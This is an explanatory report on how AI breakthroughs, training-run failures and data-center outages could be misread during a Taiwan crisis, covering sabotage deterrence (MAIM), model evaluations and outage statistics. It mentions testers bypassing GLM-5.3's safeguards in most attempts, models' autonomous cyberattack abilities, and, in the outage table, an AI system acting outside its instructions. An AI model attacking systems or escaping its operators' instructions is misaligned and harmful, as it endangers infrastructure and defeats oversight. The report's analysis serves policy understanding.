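# How leaders could misread an AI breakthrough or failure during a Taiwan crisis

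## An AI event and a Taiwan crisis in the same days

An AI event is a claimed breakthrough, a failed training run or a data-center outage that political leaders may have to interpret. Usually engineers and investors deal with such events. If one came in the same days as Chinese military exercises or a political crisis over Taiwan, leaders in Washington, Beijing and Taipei would have to decide what each event meant and whether the two were connected, with poor evidence and little time. Scholars of international relations use the word misperception for a wrong belief about what another state is doing, can do or intends, and leaders could form several at once in such a crisis. Governments have had more than seven decades of practice at interpreting each other's actions over Taiwan, but very little at interpreting an event like the halt of an AI cluster.

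### The dispute over Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, separated from mainland China by a strait. The dispute over it goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland, and the defeated government of the Republic of China retreated to the island. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. Xi Jinping, China's leader, says he will strive for peaceful reunification but will "never promise to renounce the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

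The United States has promised Taiwan weapons but not soldiers. It had a mutual defense treaty with the island from 1955, but on January 1, 1979 it switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing and announced that it would end the treaty. That year's Taiwan Relations Act commits Washington to supply the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself and to maintain the US capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The Act leaves open whether American forces would fight if China attacked, which officials call strategic ambiguity. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan added six assurances, including that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing before selling arms to Taiwan or to take a position on sovereignty over the island.

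President Donald Trump has increased the ambiguity. In a May 2026 interview he spoke of travelling 9,500 miles to fight a war and said "I'm not looking for that". He also said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package, calling it "a very good negotiating chip" with China. The Congressional Research Service notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that policy had not changed. The package was still waiting for Trump's approval when he met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan to avoid 'great turbulence'* (2026). Beijing and Taipei therefore have to infer from American behavior what the United States would do in a crisis, and some of the behavior they study may have nothing to do with Taiwan.

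Tension over Taiwan tends to rise around political events that Beijing resents. A Reuters list in the Malay Mail (2025) links most large exercises by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to such events. China tested missiles in nearby waters before Taiwan's first direct presidential election in 1996. It held several days of war games in August 2022 over a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, and more in 2023 after Taiwanese leaders travelled through the United States. Drills followed President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May 2024 and his national day speech that October. Jiang (2026), in *Timeline*, published by the state newspaper China Daily, ties the April 2025 drill to a speech in which Lai called the mainland a "hostile external force", and the December 2025 drill to an $11 billion American arms sale. The next scheduled event of this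 kind is Taiwan's presidential and legislative election in January 2028. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks Lai's party is more likely to win then because of its gains in last month's local elections.

Nothing on the Reuters list is related to AI, so past drills are a poor guide to whether an AI event could trigger one.

### Training runs, data centers and national power

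A large AI model begins as an enormous set of numbers with more or less arbitrary values. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips process text, images and other data and gradually adjust those numbers, over weeks or months, until the model's output is good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that more data and computing power have steadily improved performance for at least a decade. That is why the runs, and the buildings that house them, have grown so large.

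The chips sit in data centers, wired together in clusters to work on one model. In the industry, "frontier" refers to the most capable models and the sites that train them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so big and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. A satellite can find such a building, but it is much harder to see from outside what the chips are computing and how well it is going. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles.

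Companies run most of these projects in both countries, but their relations with government differ. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) put the number of American laboratories developing frontier models at a dozen or more, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government, which can require their help at any time. Beijing would therefore probably hear of trouble in a Chinese cluster fairly soon, while the White House might learn of an American breakthrough from a company's public announcement. Chinese officials may find it hard to believe that the White House had not known earlier.

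Both governments treat AI as a matter of national power, largely because of what it might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence would far exceed human abilities. The fear is that AI able to do AI research could improve its successors so fast that other countries could not catch up with the leader in AI or in weapons. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. But leaders' belief that such a leap is possible may be enough to affect how they read a crisis, because a president who believes it has reason to treat a company's announcement as military news.

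American officials have for some time described AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 refers to "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, remarks that the memo assumes there is a race without arguing for it.

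China's position is less clear. Its top laboratories write of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, while the major American ones name AGI or superintelligence as the goal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. When he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump*, 2026). An American who assumes a race and a Chinese official who relies on Xi's words could interpret the same training run quite differently.

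Taiwan also matters to the AI contest because it is one of the world's major semiconductor producers, and a war over the island would threaten the supply of AI chips. Anyone looking for a connection between an AI event and a Taiwan crisis therefore has a real one to start from.

### Sabotage as an open policy

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described how they expect states to behave under this fear. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts first and disables a rival's project once it looks like an imminent threat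 to that state's survival. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically attacking a data center. The three think great powers will drift toward such threats anyway, and they want to make the result more orderly, with known steps of escalation, talks about red lines and ways to verify what a data center is doing. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors.

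Whether or not MAIM would deter anyone, open discussion of sabotage as a policy gives governments a reason to suspect a rival whenever an AI project fails. Engineers whose training run collapses will still look first for a bad chip or a power fault, but their government now has a published argument for why a rival would have wanted the collapse.

Two points in Hendrycks and Khoja's defense of MAIM make the suspicion harder to dismiss. They write that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's ordinary mandate, even when little is at stake. They also argue that MAIM works without attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can prove who did it. If that is right, a saboteur doesn't need to claim the act, and investigators can learn very little from a rival government's denial. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends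 that Washington commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a hostile state attacks American AI infrastructure. That might well discourage attacks, but it would also make blaming the wrong country more damaging and make it harder for Washington to wait before responding.

All this shows a motive and a capability for sabotage, but it is not evidence that sabotage has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja cite no training run that a state has sabotaged.

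### False links and missed links

When two events happen close together, leaders can wrongly treat them as parts of one plan (a false link) or fail to see that they belong to the same plan (a missed link).

Officials can see false links between events even when AI is not involved. Heavy Chinese activity in the western Pacific made headlines in October and November 2026, and Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concludes that it was probably several overlapping operations. If so, anyone who took it for a single coordinated exercise wrongly linked separate operations. Missing a real link could be just as serious. A state planning to blockade Taiwan might try to disable an opponent's computing beforehand, and officials who blamed the outage on a technical fault would miss the warning.

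With the same evidence, guarding against one error raises the risk of the other. Suppose that analysts in Washington, to avoid missing anything, flag as suspicious any AI event within four days of a joint combat readiness patrol, Taiwan's name for a recurring PLA patrol near the island by aircraft and ships together. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts four of these patrols that month, on the 4th, 12th, 21st and 27th. Every day of the month was within four days of one, so the rule would have flagged every AI event and could not have helped analysts tell real links from coincidences. Now suppose the analysts demand proof, such as an intercepted order or malicious code that they can trace to an intelligence service. They would rarely see a false link, but they would miss real ones, because a careful saboteur leaves no such proof, or none that anyone finds within a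 week. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather.

A frightened government will lean toward the error it thinks would do less harm. AI Frontiers describes a similar choice for a single event. In its example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and set sabotage plans in motion, but the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. In its example of a miss, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first. The miss looks fatal and the false alarm only dangerous, so a government that sees things this way will accept many false alarms. The same reasoning would push it toward seeing false links between an AI event and a Taiwan crisis. But if leaders act on a false link, they can start the confrontation they feared. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that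 poor visibility could cause escalation, but answer that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defense of their proposal, but it doesn't help a leader in the middle of a crisis.

### Three days

The following case is invented.

On day 1 the PLA begins unannounced drills around Taiwan, which alone would not be unusual. Taiwan reported a large rise in Chinese air and naval activity in December 2024 that Beijing never confirmed as an exercise, and officials in Taipei described another unannounced exercise in early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026).

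On day 2 an American company says that one of its internal models has crossed a threshold that it calls AGI.

On day 3 a large Chinese training cluster stops, for unknown reasons.

These events could have unrelated causes. The PLA may have planned its drill months ago, the company may have wanted to announce its news before a competitor did, and something in the cluster's power supply may have failed. But officials in each capital could see a connection. In Beijing, it might look as if the Americans had reached AGI and then crippled the only rival that could catch up. In Washington, someone could suggest that China had learned of the model early and moved on Taiwan before the United States could use its advantage, or that Beijing had shut down the cluster itself to protect it from an attack it expected to provoke. Officials in Taipei might worry that the PLA had chosen a week when Washington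 was distracted.

The drill began before the company said anything, but this rules out less than it seems to. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax, so Chinese intelligence could have known about the model for weeks. Someone who already believes the events were planned can usually find an explanation like this for their order.

Leaders in all three capitals would face much the same questions:

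1. Is the claim true? An internal model is one that outsiders cannot test, and the word "AGI" settles little. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call it too empty a threshold to hang a threat of sabotage on.
2. Why did the cluster fail? A fault, an operator's mistake, a deliberate shutdown and an attack may all look alike from another country, and perhaps for some time from inside the building.
3. Is the drill a drill? After the exercises of May 2024, governments could plausibly read them as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for conflict, as RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) recalls.
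4. Are the events connected? There are three pairs to consider, and a link between two of the events does not bring in the third.
5. How does the other side see them? Washington may know that it did not touch the cluster. It cannot assume that Beijing knows.
6. What should be done before the answers are in?

Each answer affects the others. If the drill looks like preparation for war, sabotage of the cluster seems more plausible, and if the cluster looks sabotaged, the drill seems more serious. A mistake about one event can therefore later look like evidence about another, and officials may not recognize it as their own guess.

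Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation, as RSIS argues, so they tend to act before they know what an event means. The other side then has to interpret those precautions too. Extra surveillance can look like targeting, and talks with allies can look like a coalition forming. The United States came close to something like this in the spring of 2026. An analyst at its Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Drawing on CNN's reporting, Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

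## Judging a claimed AI breakthrough

When the American company in the invented case says that one of its internal models is AGI, officials have to find out whether the claim is true, what the system lets its owner do, and how soon. The claim could be true and have no military effect for years, or it could be exaggerated even though the model can already break into a power company's network.

### Claims that outsiders can and cannot check

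Some claims about AI are now easy to check. In autumn 2026 AI companies published a series of mathematical proofs with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Anyone can download such a file and run it. A specialist still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the company's claim, but that takes far less time than following the whole argument. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, and the Lean version followed a day later. The company published both on October 26. A mathematician in Beijing or Boston could check the result without trusting OpenAI.

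Lean checks only the theorem. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The proof is correct, but the origin of its method is disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started on the problem after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A rival government would care much more about the 88 hours, which no proof checker can confirm, than about fluids, because the speed suggests what the same agents could do on other problems.

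A statement that an unreleased model has reached AGI gives outsiders nothing to run, and the company chooses which results to show.

Developers' test scores for models they have released lie somewhere in between. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests such models. In April 2026 it examined V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as the best American models of two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results differed because the two had chosen different tests. There was no sign of invented numbers, and CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on a science test that it reran. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On one of those, which asks a model to rewrite programs in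 another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60. But V4 beat Opus by 97 to 92 on a mathematics contest, so an official who saw only that result would have put the Chinese model ahead.

CAISI's eight-month estimate compares publicly available models. It does not measure the gap between the two countries' unreleased models, which is what a president would want to know on day 2.

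### What the system lets its owner do

The term "AGI" is little help in judging a claimed breakthrough because people mean different things by it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and universities at the US Capitol in September 2025. One speaker there meant a vast supply of mental labor, "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power. Another meant "deception machines" that could keep governments and armies permanently confused. A third meant a system that greatly speeds up AI research.

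These capabilities would call for different responses during a Taiwan crisis. AI programmers would strengthen an economy and its weapons laboratories over months or years, so leaders in Beijing could wait for better information. An AI skilled at deception could affect the crisis the same day by flooding officials with false reports. Waiting would look riskiest to a rival if the company meant automated AI research. Leaders who hear only the word AGI may well assume the version they fear most.

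Participants at the Capitol meeting wanted policymakers to ask about particular abilities instead, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision. They expected these to arrive piecemeal. If they are right, AGI may not arrive on any single day, even if someone announces that it has.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case about Chinese models. Remler argues that Washington should measure what these models can do and worry less about how far they trail American ones. He thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

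The test results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, support him. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its ability to attack computer systems, including on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, treated this as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI, which is a fair reading of the ranking. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack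 small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so it is not evidence that K3 could get into a military command system. A small hospital or water company in Taiwan would still have reason to worry about K3, even though it ranks well behind the leading models.

How soon an AI ability matters depends on what else its owner needs to use it. An attacker can use working malicious code within hours, but a new weapon design would still have to be tested and produced. A shortage of chips may also cause delay, because even a brilliant research model needs computing power to run in thousands of copies.

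### What a rival can see

Released models are the best evidence that one country has of another's progress. Leading Chinese companies often publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and test it. American officials can therefore see more of Chinese AI than they might expect from a closed political system. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Washington would lose its best source of evidence and might take the restriction itself as a sign of a breakthrough.

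Besides studying released models, a rival can count chips, watch data centers go up in satellite images and estimate how much electricity they use, which helps it judge how much computing a country could do. AI Frontiers' main objection to MAIM is that new algorithms, new model designs and better ways to learn from data may matter as much as hardware and are far harder to observe. A laboratory that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing would look the same in satellite images. Its electricity use might not change either, if it used the freed computing power to train a bigger model.

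Spies can fill some of the gap by stealing internal test results or messages between researchers, but a stolen document may be out of date or deliberately planted. AI Frontiers predicts that a state that fears sabotage will put out false information that understates its progress. Companies seeking investors are tempted to overstate theirs. An American analyst therefore has reason to doubt a modest Chinese statement, and a Chinese analyst has reason to doubt a grand American one, though both statements could be true. Spying can also add to the danger, because the side that discovers it cannot easily tell whether the spies were monitoring its progress or stealing its methods.

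AI Frontiers also doubts that any of these methods would be fast enough. If a system improved itself within days, as some theorists think possible, a rival might have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking without it. That is the worst case, and nobody has shown that progress would be so sudden.

### Testing a foreign model

CAISI is the natural office for an American president to ask about a Chinese model. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, and the office now does this faster than it used to.

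| Model | Released or announced | Evaluation published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 |

The long wait for R1 somewhat overstates how slowly CAISI works, because CAISI received its orders six months after the release. Its first evaluation also covered two other DeepSeek models, and by December 2025 it needed only five weeks to report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Testing accounts for only some of the delay. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and published nine days later (CAISI, 2026). A president could presumably have seen the results before the public did. The 34 days for GLM-5.3 include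 two weeks in which Z.ai held back the weights to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The seven-day report on Kimi K3 is the closest to what a crisis would require, and it was quick because it was narrow. It covered only cyberattacks, and its overall estimate of K3's ability rested on a single set of tasks. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI planned to repeat its broader tests once Moonshot published the weights.

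In June, before the K3 report, Remler complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. He wants the department to publish assessments within 72 hours of a model's release, and he wants the Energy Department to run a classified testing program. In the invented crisis, the whole sequence from the first drill to the failed cluster takes 72 hours. Even under Remler's proposal, leaders would probably have to make their first decisions without a finished test.

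No outside tester can examine a Chinese model that its developer keeps in-house. Washington has better access to American companies' models. CAISI is the companies' main government contact for testing, and for the K3 comparison it and AISI ran American models with the safeguards switched off to see the most they could do. If the company that announced AGI cooperated, American officials could start querying its model within a day or so. Chinese officials would have no such access, and little reason to believe a reassuring summary from Washington.

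### How people read DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model of that type. Share prices hardly moved for a week, but on January 27 shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

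Much of the alarm came from a figure of about $5.6 million, which many people took to be the full cost of matching the American leaders. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier in its technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. The company had multiplied the chip time for V3's final training run by a rental price of $2 an hour, and it warned in the report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote in the journal Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000, again for computing alone. The original figure may well have been accurate, but it covered much less than the total cost investors were asking about.

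Investors also had to guess how cheap training would affect demand for Nvidia's chips. Demand kept growing, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, though many investors had reasoned that it would sell fewer chips if good AI needed fewer of them.

Senior policymakers under both Joe Biden and Trump said they had not expected R1 either, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers. This suggests that American intelligence had given no proper warning. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the US-Chinese contest by JPMorganChase's geopolitical analysts, calls R1 a "forcing event" that revealed progress already under way out of view. On that reading, the news in January reflected how little Americans knew about Chinese progress as much as it reflected Chinese skill.

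Eight months later, the official tone was nearly the opposite. When CAISI's evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it proved that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones on almost every test, and one American model cost 35 percent less on average to reach similar performance. But the comparison included GPT-5, which came out months after R1, so no one could use it to judge how large the gap had been in January or whether the shock had been justified.

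Observers still disagree about where Chinese AI progress comes from, and this matters for predicting the next surprise. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of it to copying, in which Chinese companies used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on them. JPMorganChase's analysts call it a fallacy that China can imitate but not innovate. If the committee is mostly right, Chinese advances should follow American releases, and a model that an American company keeps private should stay ahead for longer. If the bank's analysts are right, another R1 could appear without an American model to copy. Chinese companies are probably both copying and innovating to some degree, and an outsider who tests a finished model will often struggle to tell which produced it.

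### Mythos, a breakthrough behind a closed door

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave access to selected defenders of important software. They found more than 10,000 weaknesses, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers.

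Outsiders could check part of this, because a programmer who receives a report of a flaw can confirm that the flaw exists. But someone without access could not measure how often Mythos failed, how much help it had needed or what else it could do. JPMorganChase had access for testing, but its analysts say they used only public information for their study. They thought such a model could widen the gap between countries overnight and put banks, power companies and hospitals on the front line of conflicts between states. They also expected China to develop a comparable model.

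There is little evidence of how Beijing read Mythos. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China, whom it does not name, have called it a "reverse DeepSeek", presumably because this time the Chinese side was surprised. That is some evidence of how Chinese commentators reacted, but almost none of how Xi or the officials who would advise him in a crisis did.

Those officials could have read the limited release as an act of restraint, since Anthropic meant it to give defenders a head start. But an American company had chosen the defenders, and a model that finds flaws in American software can presumably find them in Chinese software too. From Beijing, the same decision might have looked like the United States sharing a new weapon only with its friends. There is no evidence that China's leaders saw it that way.

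The lead in this one ability did not last long. On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a warning about how good it was at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that it had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview, and they could get around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the method. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Neither is a neutral judge, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and the committee wants Congress to support an American alternative to Chinese models. CAISI confirmed only that GLM-5.3 was the most capable model for cyberattacks among those with published weights. Even that was a big change in less than two months. An adviser who still relied in late September on July's report about Kimi K3 would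 have told the president that China's best model was well behind.

### Timing read as a message

Officials also look for meaning in the date of an announcement. China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight on January 11, 2011, while US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was in Beijing to repair military relations. Pictures of the flight were already circulating when Gates met President Hu Jintao that day. Gates asked about the test, and Hu said it had nothing to do with the visit.

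Someone in the PLA very likely noticed the date, but a first flight was due about then anyway, since aviation enthusiasts had been photographing the aircraft in runway tests since late December. Gates told reporters that China's civilian leaders had seemed surprised by the news, and his memoir, *Duty* (2014), describes Hu turning to his officials to ask whether it was true. If Hu did not know, the flight cannot have been a message from him. It may have been one from the PLA, perhaps aimed partly at Hu, or the engineers may have flown the aircraft when it was ready. Gates had a better chance than most to find out, because he could ask China's president in person, but he still came away with only a suspicion.

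The J-20's flight showed that American estimates of Chinese progress had been too low. In 2009 Gates had said publicly that China would have no aircraft of this generation by 2020. But anyone who concluded that the flight had changed the balance of forces over Taiwan that year would have been about six years early, because the J-20 did not enter service until 2017.

Twelve years later, a phone caused a similar surprise. Huawei, the Chinese technology company that Washington had cut off from advanced chips, began selling its Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for those restrictions, was in China at the time. Within days, the analysis firm TechInsights took a phone apart and found a processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made with a more advanced process than many in Washington had thought it could use commercially. Outsiders thus confirmed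 quickly that the achievement was real, but they took longer to judge how many such chips SMIC could make and at what cost. In September, Raimondo told Congress that she was upset about the phone's release during her trip but had no evidence that China could produce the chips in large numbers.

The evidence that Huawei timed the phone's release deliberately is circumstantial. Huawei began selling it abruptly, without its usual launch event, and Chinese internet users shared doctored pictures of Raimondo as its brand ambassador. The pictures are evidence of how the public took the news, but not of who chose the date. Huawei said the release was a thank-you to customers as sales in the Mate series approached 100 million. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, since Apple was about to present a new iPhone. Huawei could easily have acted for these commercial reasons and also welcomed the political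 effect.

R1 came out on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that the technical advance was real but the timing was political, and compared it with Huawei's phone. He said Beijing wanted to show that American export controls were futile. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier the same day. The meeting shows that the government was paying attention to him, but not that it chose R1's release date.

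A more ordinary explanation, that the release was timed for the Lunar New Year, seems at least as likely. The holiday fell on January 29, 2025, and Remler describes how Chinese AI companies use the weeks around it to show off new models. Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1. DeepSeek had previewed its own in November, so a full version was on the way. If the aim was to upset American markets on inauguration day, the release failed, because they took a week to react.

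In each of these cases the events did coincide and somebody had a motive, but no public record shows that anyone chose the date for its political effect. Evidence that someone had moved the date would be much stronger than coincidence and motive. If the company in the invented case had planned to announce AGI the following month and moved the announcement up after the PLA drill began, officials would have good reason to ask why. They could mostly stop looking for a connection if the company had set the date in the spring. American investigators could ask to see the company's calendar and emails that same day, but Beijing would probably have to guess whether the date had moved, unless its intelligence services had already read those records.

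## Finding out why a training run or data center failed

When the Chinese cluster stops on day 3 of the invented case, its engineers want to restart it, and leaders in three capitals want to know whether somebody stopped it. Engineers can often restart a training run without learning exactly what went wrong, but a leader considering retaliation needs to know what broke, why, and, if someone broke it, who gave the order. Finding out what broke usually takes the least time, and finding out who gave the order takes the most.

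### Seven explanations

At least seven explanations are possible, and they leave somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What can mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Errors follow certain machines and end when engineers remove them | A damaged chip can give wrong answers without reporting an error |
| Software error | Trouble starts after a change to the code and ends when engineers undo it | An intruder may have made the change |
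| Power or cooling failure | Electrical or temperature records show trouble before the computing stops | A sudden stop in computing can itself disturb the power supply |
| Operator mistake | Records show an authorized command, and the person who gave it can explain it | People hide mistakes, and then look like saboteurs |
| Insider sabotage | An authorized person did something that had no ordinary purpose | Someone else may have stolen that person's password |
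| Foreign attack | Investigators find unauthorized access, and intelligence ties it to a government | The attacker may have worked through computers in a third country |
| AI system acting outside its instructions | The operator's records of the AI match the victim's records of the intrusion | To the victim it looks like any other attacker |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same outage. For example, an attacker may have got in because a technician was careless. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a study for the data-center research and advisory firm Uptime Institute, reports that 92 percent of surveyed operators thought human error had contributed at least a little to their significant outages.

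Nearly all the useful evidence is inside the data center. Officials in another country may be able to see only that the site is drawing less power, which can have an innocent cause. A pause in training would look much the same at first as a crash. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, tens of thousands of chips sometimes paused at once, for example to save their progress, and the data center's electricity use could then change instantly by tens of megawatts.

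Foreign officials could also read the news, but Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of public outage reports as "poor", partly because companies' own statements may be untrustworthy or badly informed.

### How often runs and data centers fail

Training runs often fail. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, ran 778,135 training jobs of all sizes in three months and recorded about 55,000 incidents. In 9,582 of these, engineers deliberately stopped a job to change its code or data. The other 44,000 to 46,000 were failures, roughly 500 a day. The count is a range because the total in the paper's text differs from the sum of its table. In most failures, an error message pointed to the problem. In about 6,000, there was no clear sign of the cause, and usually the job had hung.

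Llama 3 is the standard precedent for a single very large run. Meta trained the biggest version on about 16,000 chips and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each chip failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, an interruption would come about every half hour. This is only a rough guide, because newer chips may be more or less reliable. But any Chinese drill that lasts a day will coincide with failed training runs somewhere, and probably with many.

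Most of the failures in these figures are too minor for a president to hear about. Automated systems handled nearly all of Meta's interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. The chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful work. One broken chip can halt a whole run because all the chips work in step, but engineers replace the machine and resume from the last saved copy. A cluster that stays down for a day is much rarer and suggests a different cause, because hardware usually fails one machine at a time. Wan and colleagues describe simultaneous failures of several machines as extremely rare. Investigators of a long, cluster-wide outage should first check what the machines share, such as power, cooling, the network, storage or a recent software update, which is also what an attacker would probably target.

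Half of the operators in Uptime's 2025 survey had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years. Power problems were the main cause of 45 percent of operators' most recent such outages, though only 96 operators answered that question. Most of those operators run ordinary data centers. Donnellan and colleagues say that the failures of large AI training sites are not yet well understood, but suspect that these sites may fail more often. Some companies built them in a hurry, using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining, and equipment shortages have led some data-center owners to install substitute parts from suppliers with no track record in the industry. New clusters also tend to contain more faulty chips, as the developers of the Salamandra language models found when training on one (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). The clusters that rival governments watch most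 closely are usually the newest, so they may well be among the most likely to break down on their own.

Attacks do cause serious outages. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages in 2025 as the most severe kind, and three of them were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. The victims were the retailer Marks & Spencer, the carmaker Jaguar and the technology distributor Ingram Micro. Ransomware criminals have to tell the victim about the attack to get paid. A government sabotaging a rival's cluster would not have to tell anyone, and if it disguised the sabotage well, the outage would appear in the statistics as a power failure. The surveys therefore can't rule out successful sabotage, although nothing in them suggests that it is common.

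### A restart is not a diagnosis

Engineers at ByteDance often saw the same symptom with different causes. In one month, 62 of the company's large jobs failed because a program tried to use memory it should not have touched. The engineers' own code caused 41 of these failures, and hardware or other infrastructure caused 21. Of 26 jobs that hung, 21 did so because of infrastructure and five because of code. Wan and colleagues add that a failure just after a software update is especially hard to explain, because the update and the restart that comes with it can both introduce faults.

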